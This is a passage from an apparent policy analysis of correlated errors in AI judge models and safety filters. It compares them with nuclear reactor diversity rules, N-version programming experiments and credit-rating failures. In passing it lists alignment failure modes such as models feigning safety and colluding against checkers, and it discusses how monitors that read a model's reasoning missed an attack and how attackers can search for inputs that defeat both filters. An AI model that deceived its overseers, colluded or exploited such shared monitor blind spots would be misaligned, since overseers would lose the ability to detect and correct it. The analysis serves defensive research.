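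The study also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions and concludes that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all 15 models had guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between the errors of any two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical among human forecasters. The paper describes the three models as, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made little difference to the correlations.

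But some correlation between errors is unavoidable in forecasting. Suppose two excellent forecasters both give a 10% chance to an event that has a 10% chance, and then it happens. Their forecasts have the same error, although neither forecaster made a mistake. If the human figures come from comparable questions, the gap between models and people is still large enough to suggest a real difference.

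When a panel of judges serves as a filter or monitor, a developer could send a case to a person whenever any one judge objects, rather than follow the majority vote. This makes use of objections that a majority vote would override, but it raises more false alarms and still misses harmful answers that every judge approves.

### How much agreement should we expect?

All these measures compare observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models. Researchers disagree about what this baseline should include.

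Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example are so easy that the model and the judge always get them right. On the other 400, each is wrong half the time, independently of the other. Both will then be wrong on a quarter of the 400, or 100 questions, the same number as in the example. The joint failure ratio was 2.5 when the baseline accounted only for accuracy. If the baseline also accounts for difficulty, the ratio is 1, so there are no excess joint failures.

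Tempting wrong answers can have a similar effect. If each hard question has one wrong option that attracts three quarters of all wrong answers, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option in about 59% of their joint failures, almost the 60% in the example.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that this can happen with real data. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly a researcher re-examining his own result. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that model j gets item i right is

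P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for tempting wrong options. Then they subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether what remained was still correlated between models.

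They applied four baselines to the same HELM data:

| What the baseline includes | Excess agreement on HELM |
|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options, as in Kim and colleagues | Strong |
| Each model's accuracy, as in Goel and colleagues | Strong |
| Each model's ability, with all items equally difficult | Slightly stronger than with the two published baselines |
| Ability and the difficulty of each item | Much weaker, and slightly negative for some pairs |

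The last baseline can make a weakness shared by all the models look like a property of the test, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own results. If the models all fail the same questions because of a shared weakness, the method counts those questions as hard. Jo and colleagues therefore don't conclude that HELM's models are hardly more alike than independent models would be, though the result with this baseline could be read that way.

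They demonstrated this by changing the set of models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the excess agreement shrank to noise, even though models from one company are presumably similar. As they added models from other companies, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models began to reappear. The added models had correctly answered some questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, which showed that those questions were not hard for every model.

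The same thing happened in a controlled test where models predicted people's incomes from census data. Forty models of one type, random forests, appeared unrelated when analysed alone. Their similarity showed up only when the analysis included other types of model.

Jo and colleagues prove that when results are marked right or wrong, a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any correlation disappear. In the extreme case, the baseline treats each model's observed result on each question as certain, which leaves nothing to explain. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which causes of agreement are acceptable. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a varied set of models and questions, trying several defensible baselines, and investigating if the results differ.

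In that investigation, the models on Hugging Face formed two groups that had little to do with overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. The groups corresponded more closely to who had made the models and how, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. They could not tell whether it exists on HELM.

Goel and colleagues had found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. Jo and colleagues' results make that conclusion less certain, at least for data like HELM's.

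The choice of baseline doesn't change how many errors a given judge misses. In the example, the judge accepts 30% of the model's wrong answers, whether the cause is hard questions or a shared misconception. But the cause affects which remedy will work. If the only causes are hard questions and tempting options, adding a second judge of the same quality would reduce the share of wrong answers that both accept to about 11%. If both judges share the misconception, the second might accept the same 30%, and the developer would need a person or a judge without that misconception.

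Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested two opposite claims. One is that all models behave like a single model, so a person rejected by one will be rejected by the rest. The other is that equally accurate models disagree so much that outcomes become arbitrary. Gorecki and Hardt examined 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, and found some support for both claims. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person.

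Kim and colleagues had reached a bleaker result in a hiring simulation with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The two findings may be compatible. Each simulated firm rejected three quarters of applicants, and all the firms had the same job to fill, so many of the 20% may have been poor candidates. Agreement between judges is therefore not always a shared mistake.

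Gorecki and Hardt also found that changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model. A developer could therefore get slightly more independent checks from one judge by varying its prompt, but this probably wouldn't replace a second judge.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Similarity also matters when judges help train other models. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. On average, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gain was larger when the two models made different mistakes, so a judge seems to be less useful for training a model that resembles it.

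Leonard Dung and Florian Mai ask a broader question in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*: would different techniques for making AI behave safely fail under the same conditions? They consider seven techniques and seven conditions, or failure modes:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers avoid it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
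- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be safe.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people or models that check them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but badly in new situations.

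| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback | A judge model rates the answers by written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
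| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost, capability; collusion unclear |
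| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the result | Cost, generalisation; possibly deception and collusion |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their failure modes. They are also the easiest methods to add to companies' existing training. All three depend on a person or model recognising bad answers, so a developer who uses them together may have less protection than three separate methods would suggest. A judge model that shares the trained model's misconceptions would directly weaken two of the three.

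Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two techniques have mostly different weaknesses. It is unknown whether the techniques can work together.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call their conclusions exploratory and highly uncertain. Their lists record only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception, but one might fail in half of such cases and the other in almost none. The table is therefore useful for deciding which combinations to test, but not for calculating the probability of a joint failure.

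### What a regulator could require

A regulator could require developers to use judges from more than one model family, which would reduce the family bias that both Kim and Goel found. But on HELM, a shared developer explained very little of the agreement on errors, and the Google and Writer models would have met this requirement despite making nearly identical mistakes. The rule should therefore also require evidence that the judges' errors differ on the kind of material they will assess. That evidence should include each judge's miss rate, so that developers cannot meet the rule with a judge that is different but poor.

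Naming one official judge model would be worse. If the judge scored similar models more generously, its developer's products would have an advantage, and competitors could raise their scores by imitating the judge. Every model might then become more like it, which would make it less useful to everyone.

Human labels are the only way to find errors that the model and all its judges share, and people will find these errors only among the answers the judges accept. In the example with 1,000 questions, the judge accepts 760 answers, of which 60 are wrong. People who review only the rejected answers will never see those 60, while people who review a random 100 of the accepted answers will find about eight. Kim and colleagues recommend checking error rates against known answers for each combination of model and judge, since a judge that is accurate for one model may be badly wrong about another.

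Random checks work poorly for rare failures. If people review 300 accepted answers and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need to review about 30,000 answers without finding an error. For rare but severe harms, it takes less work to plant known examples and count how many get through. Human labels can also be wrong, as the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified showed, so a second person should check any case where every judge disagrees with the label.

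Developers could also publish how often two filters make the same mistake. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 answers as harmful, and filters A and B each miss 100 of them, including 60 that both miss. Together the filters miss 6%, but if the developer reported only that each catches 90%, readers might assume that the errors are independent and that the combined miss rate is 1%. Publishing all three counts would take one extra line in a safety report.

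To settle an argument about baselines, researchers need each model's result on each question, not just summary counts. Goel and colleagues ask developers to release these results along with their scores. Safety tests are harder to publish because the questions may be dangerous or may leak into training data. A developer could give the full results to the regulator or an outside auditor and publish only the counts.

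Results from real use would be even better than results from tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used data on 3 million job applicants to study whether algorithms from the same few vendors reject the same people. A regulator could ask for similar records from judge models, such as a sample of cases that one filter blocked and another allowed, with a human verdict on each. Developers would have to repeat the exercise whenever a supplier replaced the model inside a judge, because the old joint error rate might no longer apply.

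## Reactor protection and independently written software: a rule that requires diversity

The safety computers in a nuclear power plant often run copies of the same program, so they can make the same mistakes, just as two judge models can when they have learned from similar data. In the United States, a company that wants to put such computers in a reactor must show what would happen if one hidden fault disabled all the copies at once.

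A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as pressure, temperature and neutron flux, which indicates how much power the reactor is producing. If a measurement leaves its safe range, the system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor. The system has several identical channels, each with its own sensors and electronics. A common arrangement has four channels, any two of which can trip the reactor, so one broken sensor neither prevents a necessary trip nor causes a false one.

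This protects well against parts that wear out, because parts in different channels rarely fail at the same moment. Software doesn't wear out, but a program can contain an error that appears only at some unusual combination of pressure and temperature. If all four channels run that program, they receive nearly the same measurements and make the same mistake, much as CrowdStrike's sensors did in 2024.

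### What the NRC requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. The NRC's predecessor asked manufacturers to examine their designs for common failures as early as 1969, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for staff who review applications. A federal regulation, General Design Criterion 22, now requires designers of protection systems to use techniques such as diversity "to the extent practical". This requirement is loose, and the NRC's policy on digital systems supplies the detail. Applicants may depart from the review guidance if they explain how their alternative still complies with the regulations.

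The commissioners adopted their first full position on digital systems in 1993. It had four points:

1. The applicant had to assess the plant's diversity and defence in depth, meaning the successive layers of protection that must all fail before the public comes to harm.
2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant had to suppose that a common failure struck the digital system and work out the consequences.
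3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a different one.
4. The main control room needed separate displays and controls from which operators could start the critical safety functions by hand.

The NRC considers these failures less likely than ordinary breakdowns, so applicants could use realistic assumptions about the plant instead of deliberately pessimistic ones.

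By 2022, the NRC's staff wanted more flexibility. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the agency's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to add a risk-informed option, which considers how much a failure would add to the plant's overall risk. They approved it with edits in May 2023. Applicants can still use the 1993 method, but they can now also argue that even a very important system doesn't need a diverse automatic backup.

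Suppose a plant needs a protective function once in 1,000 years, and the analyst pessimistically assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that a common software failure disables it at that moment. The plant would then need the function and not have it about once in a million years, so the applicant could argue that a backup would add little.

The NRC expects more or less analysis depending on what the system does. A reactor trip system needs a more rigorous assessment than the chiller that cools the control room, because operators can shut the plant down if the chiller fails and the room gets too hot.

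For an important system, the applicant first tries to rule out the common failure by building enough diversity into the system or by testing it exhaustively. Exhaustive testing covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program, so it is realistic only for very simple devices. The applicant can also propose another technique, such as a timer that puts the equipment into a safe state without depending on the system's software.

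If the failure remains possible, the applicant can show that an existing system would handle it, that an operator could act in time, or that the consequences would stay within accepted limits. A diverse backup is required when the failure is a significant risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. The backup may have a lower safety grade than the main system, but the applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable both.

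The nuclear industry's trade group also wanted the requirement for separate control-room displays and controls to depend on the level of risk. Dorman's staff refused, because operators would need this equipment to take over if the digital system failed. The final policy does allow a different approach if the plant's design is equally safe.

### Six kinds of diversity

Analysts of reactor protection systems usually distinguish six kinds of diversity, following a method published for the NRC in 1994.

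| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technical approach to the same task | A digital system with an analogue backup |
| Equipment | The manufacturer or model | Two brands of controller |
| Function | The physical action that protects the plant | Inserting control rods, or adding boron to the cooling water |
| People | The teams that design, build and test | Two companies with separate staff |
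| Signal | The measurement that triggers action | High pressure, or high neutron flux |
| Software | The program | Two programs with different algorithms |

Using several kinds of diversity from this list isn't enough for a plant to pass, because two brands of controller may contain the same chip, and two teams may work from the same mistaken requirement. When an applicant relies on diversity within a digital system, the NRC also checks that the different parts don't share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could defeat both, or engineering or maintenance tools that could affect both. A later report for the NRC, from 2010, includes a method for scoring a system's diversity, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score alone cannot justify a design.

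### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Engineers often estimate the effect of common failures with the beta-factor model. Each channel fails with probability p when the plant needs it. A fraction β of those failures has a cause that disables every channel, and the rest are independent. For two channels,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 and independent causes contribute 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, almost 11 times the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent.

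| β | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.00010 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 0.00050 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding a third channel would make total failure 100 times less likely if the channels were independent, but it barely changes the likelihood when β is 0.1. Reducing β to 0.01 helps far more, even with only two channels. Beyond a certain point, then, an engineer gains more from making channels different than from adding copies.

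Analysts can estimate β for pumps, valves and relays by counting how many of the failures in operating records affected several components at once. When there are few records, they rely on expert judgement or on checklists that assign points for features such as physical separation. β is typically between about 1% and 10%.

These estimates are rough because joint failures are rare. Suppose a plant's records contain 40 failures, two of which had a shared cause. The best estimate of β is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If p is 0.01, the probability that both channels fail could be from about 0.00016 to 0.0018.

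β is even harder to estimate for software. Identical programs given identical inputs fail together, so β is close to 1 for software faults in identical channels, but there is too little experience to estimate it for different programs. Dorman wrote in 2022 that the NRC could not yet be confident in any estimate of how often digital common failures occur. The staff would therefore not accept a calculation in which better design made such a failure less likely in a highly important system. Applicants can instead use a bounding value, a probability set high enough to cover the uncertainty.

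### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

If two programs fail on different inputs, one can give the right answer when the other fails. N-version programming, first proposed in the 1970s, tries to achieve this by having several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

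The programs were good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of about 7 in 10,000. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. At least three failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input would be expected.

Some pairs came close to failing independently. Versions 6 and 22 shared 15 failures, compared with the 11 expected if their failures were independent. At the other extreme, version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written at the other university, failed on all of them.

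Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

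Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a model from the 1980s, by Eckhardt and Lee, that shows why this matters. Let a and b be the probabilities that each of two programs fails on a particular input. Across all inputs,

P(both fail) = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when the two programs tend to be more likely to fail on the same inputs, as judge models can be on hard questions. Suppose each program fails on half of the hardest 1% of inputs, independently of the other, and on no other inputs. Both then fail on 0.25% of all inputs. Multiplying their overall failure rates of 0.5% would give 0.0025%, which is 100 times too low.

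The covariance can also be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one program are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than independent programs would. This is a reason to use different signals and functions as well as different programmers. The same situation is less likely to be hard for both programs if one monitors pressure and the other monitors neutron flux than if both monitor pressure.

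### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected. They called the student programmers' process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. They pointed out that a later UCLA experiment had used a stricter process, and that only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

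Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The newer UCLA study counted identical faults but published no test of whether failures coincided, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had run that test on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

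This reply is convincing on independence, but the limits that Knight and Leveson acknowledged in 1986 still apply. They had tested one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, because different wrong answers produce no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile defence system, but not of every application. They had themselves described a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. A reactor can similarly shut down when its programs disagree, so disagreement is useful even if nobody knows which program is right.

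Voting did reduce failures, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it was useless. By the figures in their reply, the average group of three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, some 18 times less often than the average single version. An engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected about 1 failure in a million inputs, nearly 40 times fewer than occurred.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no practical experiment could show whether separately written programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, both will fail on one in a trillion. Running a trillion tests at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

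### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Few projects outside safety-critical fields used N-version programming, partly because it was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions at around N times the cost of one. AI coding agents, which write and test whole programs from a description, make extra versions cheap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

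More than half of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the ratio of ten in 1986, but that doesn't show that the agents were more independent than the students, because one very bad program raised the expected number. Within each programming language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected under independence.

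Switching language or agent often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake involved two launch conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Ron and colleagues partly blame an ambiguous specification for the shared failures. That explanation fits a smaller group of faults involving angles, but the circle mistake looks like a simple geometry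 error. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models may have learned from earlier solutions to it.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. With majority voting, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

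Voting in groups of three did reduce failures, but much of the improvement probably came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined. Without that program, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs, not far above the average for groups of three. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

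A broader study makes the limits of voting clearer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 contest-style programming problems from 12 models in five languages, using three ways of writing the prompt. They measured how much of the benefit of independence voting actually delivered:

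effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one program).

Reliability here is the share of problems on which a program, or a group of programs that vote, passes every test. Voting among five programs raised it from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 43% with three programs and fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

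### The costs of required diversity

A second system costs money for as long as the plant runs. Staff have to learn two sets of procedures and keep two sets of spare parts. If a safety requirement changes, somebody has to change both systems correctly. Using separate maintenance tools prevents one bad tool from damaging both systems, but it adds to the work.

More equipment also creates more ways to fail. If either of two protection systems can trip a reactor, and each does so by mistake once every ten years, the plant will have a false trip about every five years. The NRC also describes a partial failure, in which one part of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the displays indicate that all of it is running. Operators might take longer to understand and correct this than a complete failure to start.

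Comparing two systems can also introduce faults. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs sometimes appeared to disagree because they rounded numbers differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. This function became a source of shared failures. Its limited precision contributed to the mistake with cosines, and in 2026 it made the specification ambiguous about angles.

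Diversity rules can also delay improvements. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence, 2022) lists common-cause software failures and slow licensing among the barriers to digital systems in nuclear plants. Dorman says digital technology makes plants more reliable, so a rule that kept old analogue equipment in service longer could reduce safety. This is a good argument for the risk-informed option, provided that applicants' bounding values really are pessimistic.

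Spending the money on longer testing might sometimes do more good. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests but only about a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. For the missile program, longer testing could have removed most of the faulty versions before their outputs were put to a vote. But such testing requires a reference program that gives the right answers.

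### Which parts suit AI safety tools

AI safety tools rarely have such a reference. An engineer can specify that a reactor must shut down when pressure exceeds a limit, and then check whether it did. No comparable rule separates a harmful chemistry answer from a useful one. Two filters built from the same vague definition of "harmful" can both work as intended and miss the same dangerous answer. Testing every possible input is also impossible, because there are more possible 100-character messages than atoms in the observable universe.

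Reactor software also doesn't usually face an attacker searching for an input that defeats it. The experiments with missile programs used random inputs, while an attacker can keep trying messages until one gets past both filters. A joint failure rate measured with random inputs could therefore greatly underestimate how often both filters fail under attack.

The NRC's method of analysis applies to AI better than its numbers do. Without estimating how likely the failure is, a regulator could ask an AI developer to assume that its main filter has failed completely and explain what would still prevent serious harm. The developer would have to document why its backup is unlikely to fail in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a measure that could serve as evidence, which is the rate at which a checker misses a model's own faults divided by the rate at which it misses independently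 planted faults. If a filter misses 20% of a model's harmful answers but only 5% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and the developer should look for a different checker.

Signal diversity may be the most useful of the six kinds. The monitors that read Mythos 5's written reasoning missed the PyPI attack, whereas an alert about network traffic exposed the AISI incident. A monitor that records network connections doesn't depend on the model's account of its own actions. Two language models reading the same transcript would still rely on the same signal, even though their software differs.

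An AI backup could also be simpler than the main system, as the NRC allows for reactors. If the main filter is a large language model, the backup might be a fixed list of blocked actions, or a switch that lets staff cut off an agent's internet access. When two filters disagree, the chatbot can refuse to answer, much as the Swedish signals turned red. Refusing is usually safe, though it can do harm when a doctor needs the answer urgently.

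The NRC asks for more analysis where a failure would do more damage, and AI regulators could do the same. Requiring two different filters is easier to justify for questions about nerve agents than for swearing.

The NRC's policy covers diversity within each plant, like the two-tool arrangement in the earlier ten-system example. It doesn't stop every plant from buying the same two systems. An AI regulator worried about many companies failing on the same day would need another rule limiting how many could rely on the same pair of tools.

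Evidence of diversity would also go out of date faster for AI than for reactors. The NRC expects periodic checks that each diverse part still works, but a reactor's protection system may run for decades with few changes. An AI filter's supplier can replace the underlying model in an afternoon, possibly with the one the backup already uses.

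## Credit ratings: what happened when regulation relied on a few evaluators

The NRC expects an applicant to explain why one fault would not disable both a reactor's protection system and its backup. US financial regulators asked for nothing similar when they built credit ratings into their rules. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, graded from AAA (highest) to D (default). Grades of BBB− or better are called "investment grade". From 1975, US rules attached legal consequences to the grades of three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch. In 2007 and 2008, all three proved badly wrong about the same kind of mortgage security.

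The four developers in the Irregular incidents chose their evaluator freely, but banks and brokers had much less choice about credit ratings. Official figures on ratings also go back far enough to check whether later reforms worked.

### How an opinion acquired legal force

US bank regulators began using ratings in 1936, when they restricted banks' purchases of bonds rated below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). The larger step came in 1975 with the net capital rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The rule makes brokers hold enough liquid assets to pay their customers, and it let them hold less against highly rated bonds.

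Such a rule has to specify whose ratings count, or a broker could pay any firm for an AAA rating. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs) because their ratings were used nationwide. The SEC added four more by 2000 but never defined the term or explained how an agency could qualify. Congress created a formal registration process only in 2006.

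Other regulators also used the list. Under rules that US bank regulators adopted in 2001, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of AAA mortgage securities, $4 million to hold the same amount of ordinary home loans, and $16 million to hold the same amount of securities rated BB, just below investment grade. A bank could therefore reduce its required capital by 60% if it sold its home loans and bought AAA securities backed by similar loans.

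Pension funds and other investors wrote the same grades into their contracts with fund managers, often forbidding the managers to hold anything below investment grade. The law didn't require most of these clauses, but their effect was similar to that of regulation. When an agency cut a bond's grade below the limit, many managers had to sell it at once.

### One assumption in thousands of securities

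To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only if a large share of the loans default. The top tranche can therefore be much safer than the loans in the pool, as long as the loans don't all default together.

Imagine a pool of 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, whose top tranche loses money if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. But if there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, and 32% of borrowers default when they fall and 2% when they don't, the tranche has a 1 in 10 chance of losing money, even though the average default rate is still 5%. The tranche's safety depends heavily on how likely borrowers are to default together, so an analyst who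 got every borrower's average risk right but assumed defaults were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of a loss.

The agencies' models allowed for some correlation between mortgage defaults, but far too little. The models relied heavily on data from years when national house prices had risen, and included little data on the riskier loans that lenders were then making. Banks also pooled the middle tranches of many mortgage securities and sold new tranches of that pool, a product called a re-securitisation. The agencies rated many of the new top tranches AAA, relying a second time on the same assumption about house prices.

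The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A Senate investigation the same year reported that over 90% of the AAA ratings on securities made in 2006 and 2007 from loans to borrowers with weak credit had later fallen below investment grade. Some of the downgraded securities eventually repaid most of what they owed. But an AAA grade was supposed to mean that such a fall was extremely unlikely, and banks had set their capital on that basis. The commission called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", a phrase quoted in press releases by Egan-Jones (2026), a smaller competitor.

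### Three causes with different remedies

Accounts of the crisis often treat three causes as one: the agencies used similar methods, the companies they rated paid them, and rules made investors use ratings.

Agencies that use similar methods can make the same error even if they are all honest and nobody is required to use their ratings. If three agencies all think a national fall in house prices is very unlikely, they will all approve the same securities. A second rating then adds little information, as does agreement between the judge models described earlier.

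The issuer, the company or bank that sells the security, pays the agency that rates it. This pushes grades up, because an agency that is stricter than its rivals may lose business. Grades can rise even without this pressure, because an issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Suppose each of three agencies independently rates a security one grade too high, one grade too low or correctly, with equal probability. If the issuer publishes only the highest of the three ratings, the published grade will be two thirds of a grade too high on average. With five agencies, it will be 0.86 of a grade too high.

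If the three agencies always made the same error, an issuer would gain nothing by shopping around for the best rating. More varied methods protect against shared errors, but they also make shopping around more profitable unless the issuer has to publish every opinion it requests.

When regulation relies on ratings, demand for them no longer depends only on whether buyers trust them. A bank that needs an AAA rating to lower its capital requirement will pay for one even if it doubts the grade, so an agency can keep its customers after losing its credibility. The rules also spread the damage from bad ratings, because even institutions that would have judged the highly rated securities differently had a financial reason to buy them.

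Corporate bond ratings held up far better in the crisis than ratings of mortgage securities, even though issuers paid for both and the same capital rules and investment contracts relied on both. This suggests that the main difference was the models used to rate mortgage securities. The payment system may still have contributed, because a few large banks arranged most mortgage securities and could take a lot of business to other agencies, while a company that issued a bond every few years had much less influence.

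### The US reply: taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, addressed the mandated use of credit ratings. It gave each federal agency one year to identify any of its regulations that required an assessment of a security's creditworthiness, and any references to credit ratings. The agency then had to replace those references with a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate, and report to Congress. Agencies were to make their new standards as uniform as feasible.

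Regulators who remove ratings from a capital rule still need a way to tell safe bonds from risky ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, now defines a bond as investment grade if the risk of default is low and the bank expects full and timely repayment. Each bank must make that judgement itself, but may use a rating as one piece of evidence. If banks do their own analysis, they are less likely to make identical mistakes, but a small bank without analysts may simply rely on the rating and write a justification to fit it.

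The SEC removed credit ratings from its net capital rule at the end of 2013 and was still deleting references to them from another regulation in June 2023, almost 13 years after the Dodd-Frank Act.

Section 939A also applies only to federal regulations, so it does not cover private contracts or the rules that US states set for insurers. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) describes how private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer or a few others, have become critical for calculating how much capital insurers must hold. In private contracts, funds can still commit to using ratings. The Bloomberg US Aggregate, an index that many bond funds track, selects bonds using the middle rating of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. No statute requires a fund to use these ratings, but one that promises to follow the index relies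 on the same three agencies that the SEC recognised in 1975.

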